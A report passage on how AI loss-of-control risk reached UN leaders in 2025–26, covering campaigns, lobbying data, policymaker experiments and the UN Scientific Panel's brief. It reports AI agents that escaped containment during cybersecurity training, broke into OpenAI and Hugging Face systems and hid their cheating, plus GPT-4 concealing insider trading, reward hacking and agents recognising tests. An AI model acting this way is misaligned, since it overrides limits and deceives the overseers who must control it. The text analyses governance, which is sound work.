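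**Live demonstrations** let officials see or hear what a system can do. Before President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI, his staff showed him fake images of himself and his dog, and voice cloning that needed only three seconds of speech, the Associated Press reported in October 2023. He had also watched a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI, which his aide Bruce Reed said gave him more to worry about. Such evidence about a head of government is rare, but this account comes from one aide, and officials had been working on the order for months. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, so the effect of persuading a leader can end with the leader's term.

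A cloned voice is much easier to demonstrate than a loss of control. The research group Apollo Research came closer to demonstrating the latter at the 2023 Bletchley summit, where it presented a test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 played a stock trader in a simulated company. Under pressure to make money, the model used an illegal tip and hid this from its manager. An official watching would need a technical adviser to explain how much the researchers had arranged in advance.

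In a **tabletop exercise**, participants play governments and AI companies over several imagined years of AI progress and make decisions with incomplete information. Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues have described what facilitators saw in 43 sessions of one such game, *Intelligence Rising*, over four years. The facilitators saw races between players repeatedly make the situation more dangerous, and found that cooperation was important in avoiding catastrophe. The people who run the game also wrote its rules, so players who conclude that racing is dangerous may partly be learning what the designers believe. The exercise takes hours and needs trained facilitators. A deputy minister might make time for it, but a president almost certainly won't during high-level week.

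### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

Campaigners time mass statements to high-level week because leaders and journalists are already in New York. The best example is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which two research organizations, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched on 22 September 2025. Maria Ressa, the Nobel Peace Prize winner who now co-chairs the Scientific Panel, promoted the idea from the Assembly's podium. The statement urged governments to agree on red lines for AI that are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026, whereas the open letters for a special session asked UN officials to arrange a discussion.

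A red line is a ban on a use or behavior of AI that governments consider too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. The organizers suggested that governments might ban uses such as giving an AI system authority over nuclear launches or conducting mass surveillance. Governments might also ban developers from building systems that can copy or greatly improve themselves without human authorization, or that people cannot shut down immediately if they lose control. But the campaign did not endorse any particular line and left the choice to scientists and diplomats.

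That made the statement easy to sign. By July 2026 it had more than 300 prominent supporters, over 90 supporting organizations and 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, the leading prize in computer science. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton, both signed, as did the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao and the Chinese AI company Z.ai. Critics would find it hard to dismiss such a group as hostile to technology or as a Western bloc.

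The campaign counted 11 former heads of state and ministers, including Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia and Mary Robinson of Ireland. These political names carry less weight because former leaders can get a meeting with their successors but no longer instruct anyone at the UN.

The organizers proposed several routes to an agreement, which make it possible to check their progress:

| Proposed route | Position in early December 2026 |
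|---|---|
| Willing countries promote red lines in the G7, G20 and BRICS | France made AI safety a priority of its G7 presidency; no agreed red lines known |
| The Scientific Panel publishes a brief on red lines that inspectors could verify | A general preliminary report in July; no such brief known |
| Governments endorse initial red lines at the Delhi AI summit in February | The organizers held a workshop during the summit but report no endorsement |
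| The Global Dialogue produces an outcome document on red lines in July | The chairs' summary names four areas of convergence, none on advanced AI |
| The Assembly invites negotiations, or a group of ministers launches them, by December | Leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the European Commission asked UN members to explore a new institution; no treaty talks known |

With less than four weeks to go, the campaign will almost certainly miss its deadline. In Geneva in November, governments even retreated on autonomous weapons, one of the campaign's examples. The deadline was never realistic by diplomatic standards, since the fastest of the earlier campaigns at the Assembly took almost four years to get a treaty. Setting it probably helped to attract attention in 2025, but governments may take the next deadline less seriously.

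The closest thing to a success is the September 2026 call for control, which includes capability thresholds that would trigger a meeting. Such thresholds are much weaker than a ban, and there is no good evidence that the Red Lines campaign caused the governments to propose them. Aguirre, who had spoken in favor of red lines at AI Safety Connect, welcomed the week's appeals but still wanted a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, especially AI that repeatedly improves itself.

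The campaign mainly measures its progress by its activity. It reported that it had dealt with diplomats from over 20 countries and held six workshops in five countries in six months, one of them with 76 experts from 16 countries. The organizers found it encouraging that the same six dangers, including loss of control, cyberattacks and harm to children, came up "independently" at every workshop. But they convened the workshops themselves, and their own list of examples covers most of those dangers. They also named US Vice President JD Vance among leaders who had supported binding international guardrails, which is hard to reconcile with his administration's opposition to international control of AI.

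### Changing a delegation's instructions from home

ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, has the largest published record of direct persuasion. Its staff contact lawmakers individually, explain the risk in a meeting and ask them to sign a public statement. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) reports that they had briefed 279 lawmakers by March 2026. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* reports that the total had passed 400 by August, in the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany.

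The main test of this outreach has been in Britain. The most detailed assessment is *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by lgonza and a co-author, who declare a conflict of interest because they belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI. They report that 125 lawmakers had signed by 5 May 2026, 93 in Westminster and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures. About three people did the work, averaging roughly 30 signatures per person per year. Of the politicians who were not already supporters when they met ControlAI, 48.5 percent later signed.

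ControlAI held a little over 160 meetings. Even if this rate applied to all of them, it would account for only about 78 of the 125 signatures. The other politicians must have signed in other ways, for example by email or before their briefing began. Messages from voters account for few of these signatures. ControlAI's British subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails, which won an estimated five to ten supporters, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails.

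García Martínez, who leads ControlAI's work with the British parliaments, describes her experience of this in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. Politicians themselves, and not only their staff, attended 126 of her 140 introductory briefings. The first ten supporters were the hardest to get. After 40 or 50, members began introducing her to their colleagues, and she believed that the message was spreading "faster and faster". But growth slowed after the first 100 supporters. ControlAI took about a year to pass 100, in December 2025, or around eight a month. The next 25 took five months, and in August it was still giving the total as "over 125".

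The comparison with other campaigns is more favorable. García Martínez dates her first briefings to September 2024, three months before lgonza's starting point. Counting from then, ControlAI still gained about 75 supporters a year, compared with about 45 for Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill. Zero Hour could also rely on years of public concern about climate change. But Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, another campaign in the comparison, won a binding climate law within three and a half years. ControlAI's supporters have secured two debates in the House of Lords and tabled an amendment that would let a minister order the shutdown of AI systems or data centers in an emergency. The House of Commons had not considered the amendment when lgonza wrote, so the claim that this outreach is among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction goes well beyond the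 evidence.

It is also unclear what the signatures commit anyone to. The British statement asks for binding regulation of the most powerful systems and does not mention a ban. In *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026), Luciana Berger, who leads the campaign in the House of Lords, says success would mean recognizing superintelligent AI as a security threat, with guardrails, and "serious and significant investment" in Britain's own AI capabilities. A minister could meet the second aim by funding more AI development.

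For the UN, the bigger difficulty is that ambassadors take instructions from ministers, not backbenchers, and ministers hear mostly from industry. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza found records of 530 meetings between British ministers and the AI industry or its allies, and about one with ControlAI. At the department responsible for AI, industry voices outnumbered all others by almost nine to one. Ministers have good reasons to meet companies, and ControlAI chose to concentrate on Parliament. Still, a hundred sympathetic members of Parliament may have little effect on what Britain's delegation says in New York.

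ControlAI's Canadian campaign is closer to the UN's business because its *Campaign Statement* asks the government to negotiate an international ban on superintelligence, with verification. If ministers agreed, Canadian diplomats would be instructed to seek that ban. ControlAI reports that a single employee briefed 34 lawmakers in February 2026. The group has also given evidence to four parliamentary committees, and more than 30 lawmakers had supported the campaign by August.

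ControlAI advertises briefings for more than 100 "members of Congress and staff", but lgonza counts only 18 members among them. Briefing staff is sensible, since they write the memos, but the total doesn't show how many politicians were persuaded.

### What experiments show about officials' beliefs

None of these campaigns has a comparison group. Lawmakers who accept a meeting about superintelligence may already be worried, and some would have become worried anyway as AI improved. García Martínez herself gives part of the credit to sexualized deepfakes and the visible pace of progress. To separate a briefing's effect from other influences, researchers have to choose at random who receives one.

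*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and two colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments in Brazil, where mayors are directly elected and control much of local policy. In the larger one, the researchers worked with the national association of municipalities at a convention for 1,818 mayors. They randomly invited 881 to a session on research showing that reminder letters persuade people to pay their taxes. Fifteen to 24 months later, they asked municipal officials whether their town was sending such letters. In the comparison group, 32 percent of towns were, and attending the session raised the probability by 10 percentage points.

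Only 37.9 percent of the invited mayors came, so the 10-point effect among attendees amounts to about 4 points across everyone invited (0.379 × 10 = 3.8). An organization that invited 1,000 such mayors could expect around 38 additional towns to adopt the policy. That is a large effect for a 45-minute talk, but it is far below the one-in-two success rate that ControlAI reports, even though the policy only required mayors to send some letters.

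The other experiment examined beliefs directly. Researchers asked 764 officials, mostly mayors, to estimate how much early childhood programs improve test scores, then offered to sell them the result of a real study. The officials were willing to pay about $36 on average, from a budget the researchers provided. They generally moved their estimates toward the findings, although about a quarter did not change their minds. There was little sign that officials rejected unwelcome results, but J-PAL's *Measuring the impact of information on mayors' policy decisions* warns that early childhood programs are not politically charged in Brazil. Officials may respond differently to evidence about international control of AI, which is politically charged in Washington.

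Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville studied how officials weigh evidence. They surveyed 400 people, mainly at workshops and offices of two development banks. About 21 percent were policymakers, and the rest were aid staff and researchers. Participants estimated how much a program would raise school enrollment, saw results that Vivalt and Coville had varied at random, and estimated again.

The benchmark was Bayes' rule, which describes how far new evidence should move a belief. Someone who expects an effect of *m* and reads a study that found *y* should move to *m* + *k*(*y* − *m*). The weight *k* is the variance of the original belief (a measure of how uncertain it is) divided by the sum of that variance and the study's. Suppose an official expects a gain of 2 points and an equally uncertain study finds 4. Then *k* is one half, and the official should expect 3. If the study's variance is three times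 that of the official's belief, *k* is one quarter, and the official should expect 2.5.

*How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) found that people paid too little attention to how precise a study was. They also gave more weight to results that were better than they expected than to results that were worse. Together, the two biases could lead them to expect an effect almost 10 percent larger than someone following Bayes' rule would. The range they were 95 percent sure contained the true effect was 31 percent too narrow. The policymakers started out more confident than the researchers, although they knew less about the programs.

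If this carried over to AI, a president who heard about cures for cancer and loss of control in the same briefing would be moved more by the cures. But AI is very different from school enrollment, and Hjort and colleagues found little difference in how mayors responded to good and bad news. The neglect of uncertainty is perhaps the more useful warning, since an official may remember the extinction figure from Glenn's slides and forget how few researchers answered the question. Vivalt and Coville found that people judged precision better from a study's sample size than from a statistical margin of error, so briefers should include the sample size.

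There is little evidence on what officials think about AI itself. Sophia Hatz, Noemi Dreksler and colleagues surveyed local policymakers in the United States in 2022 and 2023 and published the results in 2025. The officials worried most about surveillance, misinformation and political polarization, and many felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. Between the two surveys, support for regulation rose to a majority among Republicans. ChatGPT had come out in the meantime, and using it may have influenced them more than any briefing. There does not seem to be a comparable survey of heads of government or UN delegates.

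### Which message, and from whom

Parliamentary staff told García Martínez that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction", but more than 100 lawmakers did. This shows that the word does not rule out support, but she had no milder version to compare it with, and other parts of the statement make it easier to sign. It attributes the warning to Nobel Prize winners, scientists and company chiefs, so a signer need not personally believe that extinction is likely. It then praises AI for science and medicine, and ends by calling on the government to keep a promise it had already made.

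In experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, headlines about AI as an existential threat made readers more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about the harm AI does today. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published the results in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. Other participants read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and every group worried more about present harms than about catastrophe. These findings count against a common criticism, that talk of future catastrophe distracts people from present harms. A briefer can therefore probably start with deepfakes or cyberattacks and go on to loss of control without reducing concern about either. Leaders have less time than survey participants, however, so an ambassador with three minutes to speak has to choose between the two subjects.

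Some governments at the UN mainly want access to AI, so it is easier to start a conversation with them about its benefits than its risks. But the discussion may then stay on benefits, as it largely did in the Assembly's resolutions.

A field experiment with thousands of American state legislators suggests that the form of the message matters less than many experts assume. Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff emailed the legislators about AI policy, using a story in some messages and expert information in others, and reported the results in the *Policy Studies Journal* in 2023. Both kinds of message attracted more interest than a neutral one, and the story did about as well as the expert information. The study measured clicks and interest in a webinar, which indicate attention but not whether any legislator's position changed.

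No comparable experiment has tested messengers, and there are only suggestive cases. On 24 May 2023 British prime minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and their joint statement mentioned "existential threats". Two weeks later he announced the summit that produced the Bletchley Declaration. Company chiefs can clearly get a head of government's attention, as they later did in the Security Council. But Sunak was already interested in AI, and the companies stood to gain from being present when he designed the rules.

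Employees who criticize their own companies may be more believable. Someone who gives up a well-paid job has less obvious reason to exaggerate than someone selling a product. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could cause human extinction, and a senior colleague who remained there estimated the chance at above 10 percent within a decade. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported that such warnings had alarmed Congress and that one House Democrat wanted to "act with urgency". It is hard to tell how much the messengers mattered, though, because other events had also drawn attention to AI risk. AI agents had broken into Hugging Face that summer, and a few days before Solender's report, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) was already describing American and British bills to ban superintelligence.

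Scientists have fewer commercial interests than company executives, and Peter Haas's work on expert networks suggests that governments listen to scientists most when the scientists agree with each other. They often agree about the dangers of present-day AI, but they disagree about how likely people are to lose control of an AI system and how soon that could happen. A briefer who hides this disagreement risks losing the leader's trust when another expert gives a different view.

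### From mayors to heads of government

A mayor who learns about reminder letters can send them the following month, but leaders outside the few countries with frontier developers can do little about superintelligence alone. One British politician interrupted García Martínez to say, "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do." García Martínez now brings up possible next steps much earlier. In New York, a next step might be a sentence in a speech, a co-sponsorship or a change to the delegation's instructions for the Global Dialogue.

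The Brazilian mayors also heard the evidence from an association they trusted, and in their own time, whereas heads of government rarely sit through research presentations. Vivalt and Coville note that senior officials often depend on briefings from people like the ones they studied, so the findings on mid-level officials may still be relevant to a president. An afternoon with a foreign ministry's AI adviser may therefore be more useful than five minutes with the minister.

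Campaigners could test some of this at the Assembly, but they would struggle to detect a realistic effect. Suppose an organization offered a briefing to a random half of the 193 missions, then checked which leaders mentioned loss of control in the general debate. If 20 percent of leaders from the uninvited countries did so, the invitation would have to raise the rate by about 16 percentage points for the experiment to have a good chance of detecting the effect. If attendance were as low as in Brazil, the briefing would need to have an effect of about 42 points on the countries that attended. An effect of the size that Hjort and colleagues found would be too small to detect.

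Understanding would be much easier to measure. UNITAR held its 2024 seminar on two consecutive days. If it used that schedule again, it could randomly assign each delegate to one of the days and give everyone a short quiz on the second morning, when only half had taken the course. Sixty people would be enough to detect a large gain in knowledge, and the quiz would cost almost nothing.

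## How does the UN's scientific panel inform leaders about loss of control?

Unlike campaigners, who have to ask governments for a hearing, the Scientific Panel has a right to one. Under resolution 79/325, its co-chairs brief the General Assembly up to twice a year and present a yearly report at the Global Dialogue. In May 2026, one co-chair apparently expected the other members to exclude the subject of loss of control, but in July the panel told governments that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems. It published a separate brief on loss of control on 21 September, as national leaders were arriving in New York.

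### Forty experts and no government editors

*UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’* reports that the panel drew more than 2,600 candidates from 140 countries (Shein, 2026). Guterres recommended 40 of them (IISD, *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*), and the Assembly voted in February 2026 to appoint them for three-year terms. He hoped the panel would let all states, whatever their technological capacity, engage "on an equal footing" (Euronews, 2026).

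The panel's members come from 37 countries in all five of the UN's regional groups, with two each from China, Germany and the United States. They include philosophers, doctors, lawyers and economists as well as computer scientists. They elected Bengio and Ressa as co-chairs. Bengio is a computer scientist who also helps to run LawZero, a nonprofit that researches safer AI. Ressa is a journalist who co-founded the Philippine news site Rappler.

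The co-chairs explained their methods to the Assembly on 19 June, in a session recorded in UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). Members had divided themselves into seven working groups:

- AI science and its likely direction
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- economic effects
- security, systems and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
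- culture, individual flourishing and child safety
- management, governance and reliability

The security group, whose subjects also included energy use and electronic waste, was mainly responsible for covering loss of control. Any member could read another group's drafts and attend its meetings. A smaller editorial team with volunteers from every group settled urgent questions. The members met in person for three days in Madrid and more than 60 times online. They published their preliminary report on 1 July, less than four months after their first meeting.

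Governments have far less control over the Scientific Panel than over its obvious model, the UN's climate panel (IPCC). Governments help to choose the IPCC's questions, review its drafts and approve its summary for policymakers line by line. Neither governments nor the UN approve what the Scientific Panel writes. Tony Oweke, who represented the developing countries in the negotiations, describes how this came about in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. His bloc wanted governments to have a modest role in guiding the panel, but richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The two sides never agreed on detailed rules, so the panel's leaders have to write their own.

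Line-by-line approval is slow and can weaken a text, but it forces officials from each government to read every sentence. A minister also can't easily disown a summary that his or her own delegation approved. The Scientific Panel can report faster and more candidly without this process, but governments can ignore its report, which opens with a disclaimer that it does not represent the UN's views.

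AI is advancing too fast for a yearly report to keep up. In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) cited a doubling time of four to seven months for the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete. Glenn's panel had cited about seven months. At the newer rate, the tasks become three to eight times longer in a year. The preliminary report also gave 45 percent as the top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of academic knowledge. By November, Anthropic was reporting 74 percent for a new model, though with the help of tools. The scientific panel may therefore also publish thematic briefs whenever it likes, but Oweke notes that these get less scientific scrutiny than the yearly reports.

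### Resistance to "more hypothetical" dangers

A slide that Glenn prepared for the Council of Presidents in May 2026 consists of remarks attributed to Bengio. He regretted that the panel had no working group on AGI and described its members as "much more worried about current harms", along with inequality, concentrated power, human rights and the environment. He agreed that these mattered, but reported "pushback against what is more hypothetical" from members with ties to industry and from "ordinary academics". He expected the panel to mention that AI systems can deceive people, but not to mention loss of control as a plausible consequence.

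This account is second-hand and gives one side of an argument. Glenn was campaigning for an AGI working group at the time, and Bengio had been warning about loss of control for years. The members who resisted had a reasonable case, because their mandate was to assess evidence, and in the spring most of the evidence on loss of control came from laboratory tests. The same report would also have to cover lawsuits alleging that chatbots had contributed to users' deaths.

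Ressa's speech to the Assembly in June supports part of Bengio's account. She said that members had found it easy to agree across national lines, but that 40 scientists who must reach consensus "build toward the center". For that reason, she said, governments should read the coming report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". She did not say which concerns had been left out.

The published report did include loss of control. In the summary, the panel wrote that the gap between AI's capabilities and people's methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It also wrote that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents will follow instructions, and that evidence of violations is accumulating. Loss of control is the first of nine issues listed in the section on agents.

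According to the scientific panel, operators give AI agents more freedom to act because this makes the agents useful. Operators test an agent to check that it is safe, but a good result proves little if the agent recognized the test, a problem that Glenn's panel had also raised. Developers also reportedly use AI to write about three quarters of their new code. Some forecasters expect this to speed up progress further and produce systems that are even harder to control.

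Either Bengio was too pessimistic in May, or he and his allies won the argument in the last few weeks, but there are still signs of a compromise. The panel mentioned AGI and superintelligence only in passing, when explaining how the meaning of "AI" keeps changing. It described no scenario in which people lose control and did not say how bad one might be. Its subjects for future briefs included the environment, child safety and the use of AI in courts and in space, but not loss of control.

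The report also omits the disagreement over loss of control, although the panel's mandate is to document where scientists disagree as well as where they agree. It describes "broad consensus" among the 40 members without mentioning that some of them thought loss of control too speculative to include, or why. That information would have been useful to leaders, who hear confident claims from both sides and have few ways of judging between them.

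In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, outside critics Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) made the opposite complaint to Bengio's. They objected that the panel had emphasized frontier AI and catastrophic risk and given less attention to the harms of existing systems, and they suspected that this reflected the research interests of its most prominent members. The report's eight main findings do not really support this. Two are about advanced systems being hard to test or control, and the other six cover concentrated development, neglected languages, unequal capacity, the conditions that make AI useful, misinformation and human rights. But Tucker and colleagues also asked the panel to explain how it ranks its topics, and an explanation would help both sides.

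Governments had shown little interest in loss of control before the report came out. None of the four blocs that spoke at the June briefing raised it. The Group of 77 and China asked how the panel would help developing countries get technology, financing and data. The European Union proposed nine subjects for briefs, among them cybersecurity, education, jobs and children. By then, the incident that the first brief would cover had begun inside OpenAI, but the company had not made it public.

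### The incident and the September brief

Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks escaped the restrictions meant to contain them and broke into some of the company's own systems and some of Hugging Face's. Nobody was telling the agents what to do at each stage, and some of them tried to hide their cheating. Both companies disclosed what happened, and the research group METR investigated independently.

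The panel drew on all three accounts for its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The brief defines loss of control by whether people can "reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous system. The word "reliably" matters because people did stop the agents in this case. The panel presents the incident as a warning about one route to loss of control, not an example of the worst outcome.

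Bengio set out the central argument in the accompanying press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026). Researchers had long thought that loss of control could follow from three conditions:

| Condition | What it means | Who could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| A misaligned goal | The system pursues something its developers did not intend | Developers, through better training |
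| Capability | The system is able to pursue that goal | Developers, by limiting what they build |
| A permissive environment | Security and oversight leave the system room to act | Developers and anyone who runs the system |

According to Bengio, all three came together that summer "in a real system, not a laboratory". This partly answered the members who had called such dangers hypothetical. The incident happened during a company's tests, so "not a laboratory" is a slight overstatement, but the damage reached another company's working systems.

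The panel drew two lessons from the incident. The immediate one was that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked and safeguards were not keeping pace with capabilities. The panel was more worried about the second, that current training methods can give agents goals of their own, leading them to knowingly break safety rules and hide what they do. Developers reward agents for good results, so an agent may learn to get the reward without doing the task (reward hacking) or to interfere with the scoring (reward tampering). Greater capability can make this worse, because a more capable agent is better at finding loopholes and hiding its use of them.

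The panel declined to estimate how likely severe loss of control is, or when it might happen. It noted that some experts consider human extinction plausible and others think it highly unlikely, and it concluded that no reliable estimate exists. It did not, however, treat this uncertainty as reassuring. People had halted these agents, but that is little evidence that they could halt more capable ones. Leaders who want a number will find the brief frustrating. However, a precise figure would have been less honest, and the brief is harder to misquote than the extinction survey in Glenn's slides.

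Perhaps the most useful finding for diplomats is that no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognize every emerging pattern. Failures can also spread across borders, just as a fault in one company's tests spread to other companies. These are practical reasons for governments to share reports of serious incidents. The Assembly left such sharing out of the Global Dialogue's terms in 2025.

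The panel is allowed to inform policy but not prescribe it, so the brief contains no recommendations. It describes how people in aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity manage danger, and offers these methods as options. The press release came closer to giving advice. In it, panel member Qinghua Lu said that "we need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones", and the panel said that the traditional model of safeguarding was "unravelling". The UN news service's headline, reprinted by Global Issues as *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), made the panel's message sound like a demand.

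Governments have partly created this difficulty. In June the Group of 77 asked the panel for "concrete and actionable recommendations", which its mandate does not allow it to give. The European Union asked how the panel would convey that a finding clearly called for action without exceeding that mandate. The September press release seems to be one attempt to answer that question.

### Misalignment or corporate failure?

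Two weeks after the brief came out, the researchers Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) forcefully criticized it in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, arguing that the panel had presented a company's negligence as a technical mystery. Virginia Dignum served on the advisory body that first recommended creating the panel, so she is not opposed to the idea of one.

Critics first objected to the panel's choice of case. They argued that the panel could have started with any AI incident, and that picking one involving agents implied that agents pose a new kind of danger. They saw the incident as a familiar failure of secure design and oversight that happened to involve an agent. The panel has not published its reasons for choosing the case, but the most likely are that it was recent and well documented, and that leaders would have heard of it. Those are good reasons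 for a brief aimed at high-level week, but they do not make the case typical.

Their main objection was to the framing. They wrote that the system technically did not fail, because it "did exactly what it was built to do". Its developers had given it a fixed goal, closed off the legitimate ways of reaching it and left the rules weak, so harmful shortcuts became the logical route. Yet this is close to what many alignment researchers mean by misalignment, in which a system pursues the goal it was trained on in ways its developers never wanted. The two sides largely agree about what happened but disagree about whether to describe it as a property of the system or as the conduct of a company. The second description makes it much clearer whom to hold responsible.

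The panel had expected some of this criticism. Its brief explained that words such as "goal" and "cheat" were shorthand for observable behavior, which resulted from "deliberate corporate choices" about training and deployment, and did not imply a humanlike mind. Tucker and colleagues replied that the panel broke this rule when it wrote elsewhere that some agents "willingly took the risk of getting no reward at all" for the benefit of the group. They consider it a mistake to read motives into text that a model generates because the text is plausible.

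They are right about "willingly", which suggests more than anyone can know from a log. Clement Delangue, whose company was the victim, also complained to the Security Council that AI is talked about as if it were a person. But the danger does not depend on what the agents experienced. If a system hides its actions from the people monitoring it, those people have lost some control over it, whether or not it "wanted" to hide anything.

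It is hard to choose between the two views without knowing what would have happened with better security. If OpenAI had followed every standard practice and the agents had stayed contained, Tucker and colleagues would presumably regard the problem as solved. The panel would probably say that the goals formed in training were still there, and that a more capable agent might escape stronger containment. Companies also want to sell agents that can use email, bank accounts and the internet, so they can't keep every agent isolated. This gives the panel the stronger argument about the future, though its critics explain well what went wrong in 2026.

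Tucker and colleagues prefer **liability** as a remedy, with companies paying for the harm they cause. They think this gives governments enough reason to act without relying on contested claims about catastrophe. The panel called liability an established way to put the costs of unsafe activity on those responsible. But it also said that it can be difficult to prove what caused the harm, decide what counts as reasonable care, and cover losses too large for one firm.

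The last difficulty is serious because a company can lose only what it owns. Suppose a company with assets of $100 billion runs a 1 percent risk of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company's expected loss is only $1 billion, so liability gives it no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. Economists call such a firm judgment-proof. Liability should work reasonably well for a breach like the one at Hugging Face, which is probably far below that scale. For catastrophic risks, governments would also need other measures, such as compulsory insurance or safety rules that apply before any harm occurs.

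Salvaggio (2026) made a related complaint about the July report in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*. The panel defined AI as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act", and Salvaggio objected that this leaves out the people who design and train them. He pointed out that elsewhere in the report the panel traced harm mainly to "design and deployment decisions". Governments often copy definitions from UN documents into their own policies, so the wording could matter more than it seems.

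### Who checks the panel

Tucker and colleagues also called the panel itself opaque, a criticism they had detailed in July. The panel named its four donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic group funded by technology wealth) but not the amounts or conditions of their funding. It did not publish declarations of its members' interests or explain how it settles disagreements. The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database, and even the IPCC, which keeps them confidential, has a committee to review them.

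The panel's members have promised not to take instructions from any government or other source, and the UN staff who help with drafting answer to the panel on matters of content. These rules protect the panel against interference by states and UN officials, but they do less about conflicts of interest from a member's job or investments. Oweke counts four members whose main posts are at large American technology companies. In June, the European Union asked how the panel manages such conflicts in practice.

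On 25 September, during high-level week, Byline Times published Nafeez Ahmed's investigation, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*. Ahmed (2026) alleged that the panel has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and reported that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest. Such ties would not show that anyone changed a finding. The brief was embarrassing for OpenAI, so it seems unlikely to have been meant as a favor to the company, although Tucker and colleagues think that stories about uncontrollable AI help companies by making their products look powerful. There are funding ties on all sides of this debate. Tech Policy Press, which published both Salvaggio and Tucker and colleagues, has also received money from the Omidyar Network.

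The practical risk for leaders is that governments now have a respectable reason to set aside panel findings they dislike. The panel could largely remove that excuse with fairly little effort by publishing its members' interests.

### How far leaders moved

The incident had its clearest effect on the panel. In May, by Bengio's account, members were resisting the subject of loss of control because they considered it hypothetical. It was not on the list of planned briefs on 1 July, but 82 days later the panel devoted its first brief to it. As in the accidents that Thomas Birkland studied, an organized group was ready to use the event. The panel had a co-chair who wanted to raise the issue, a working group that had studied it and the power to publish without asking governments. The IPCC could hardly have responded to such an incident in the same summer.

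It is harder to show that the panel changed leaders' thinking. Finland, Norway and their co-signatories issued their call for control of frontier AI on the same day as the brief. Their officials must have settled the wording earlier, so the published brief cannot explain the call, though some officials may have seen drafts or spoken to panel members. The incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face is a better explanation because it closely matches the recent AI behavior that the signatories described. Foreign ministries had also had time to absorb it through the companies' disclosures and METR's investigation.

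Comparing July with September supports the same conclusion. In July, governments had the panel's report, with its warning about control, but the chairs of the Global Dialogue left advanced AI out of their four areas of agreement. In September, after the incident, 22 leaders and ministers signed a statement about it. The comparison is rough, because the chairs had to summarize a meeting of 163 delegations, whereas Finland and Norway needed only governments that were willing to sign. Campaigners had also had two more months to lobby.

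The panel probably improved leaders' understanding more than it drew their attention. Most countries have no staff who can assess a frontier model, and until September their diplomats had to rely on accounts from the two companies involved and an American research group. The panel, whose members include scientists from China, Russia, Burkina Faso and Brazil, gave them an explanation that an ambassador can send to a skeptical government more easily than a company's blog post. It also gave governments a shared definition of loss of control, which they had lacked, and Bengio presented the findings to the Security Council two days later.

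Nobody seems to have checked whether leaders have taken up the panel's language. A researcher could search their speeches and later UN texts for the three conditions or the definition, which are distinctive enough to trace. Early signs of uptake are weak, since loss of control apparently did not come up when the Second Committee voted in November on the Russian draft supporting the panel's work.

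The panel's first full yearly report is due in 2027, and all 40 members will have to agree on it. Agreeing on a thematic brief about one well-documented incident was relatively easy. For the full report, members will have to decide how much space to give loss of control alongside jobs, languages and children's safety, and whether to tell governments this time about disagreements among themselves.

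## What happened when the subject reached leaders in September 2026?

On 21 September 2026, the day the Scientific Panel published its brief on loss of control, Norway and Finland released a joint call for tighter control of frontier AI. Over the following week, 128 delegations talked about AI in the general debate, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic told the Security Council that people could lose control of the technology. Companies and a few governments made further promises that autumn in Washington and Paris. The Assembly does not appear to have adopted anything on frontier AI by early December.

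### The call from Norway and Finland

The *Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, on the website of the President of the Republic of Finland, makes a separate demand of each of three groups:

| Who should act | What the signatories asked for |
|---|---|
| Companies | Transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks |
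| Governments and regional organizations | Common standards, shared reports of serious safety incidents, and access to expertise and trusted evaluation for countries in every region |
| UN member states | Better use of existing mechanisms, and exploration of a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds |

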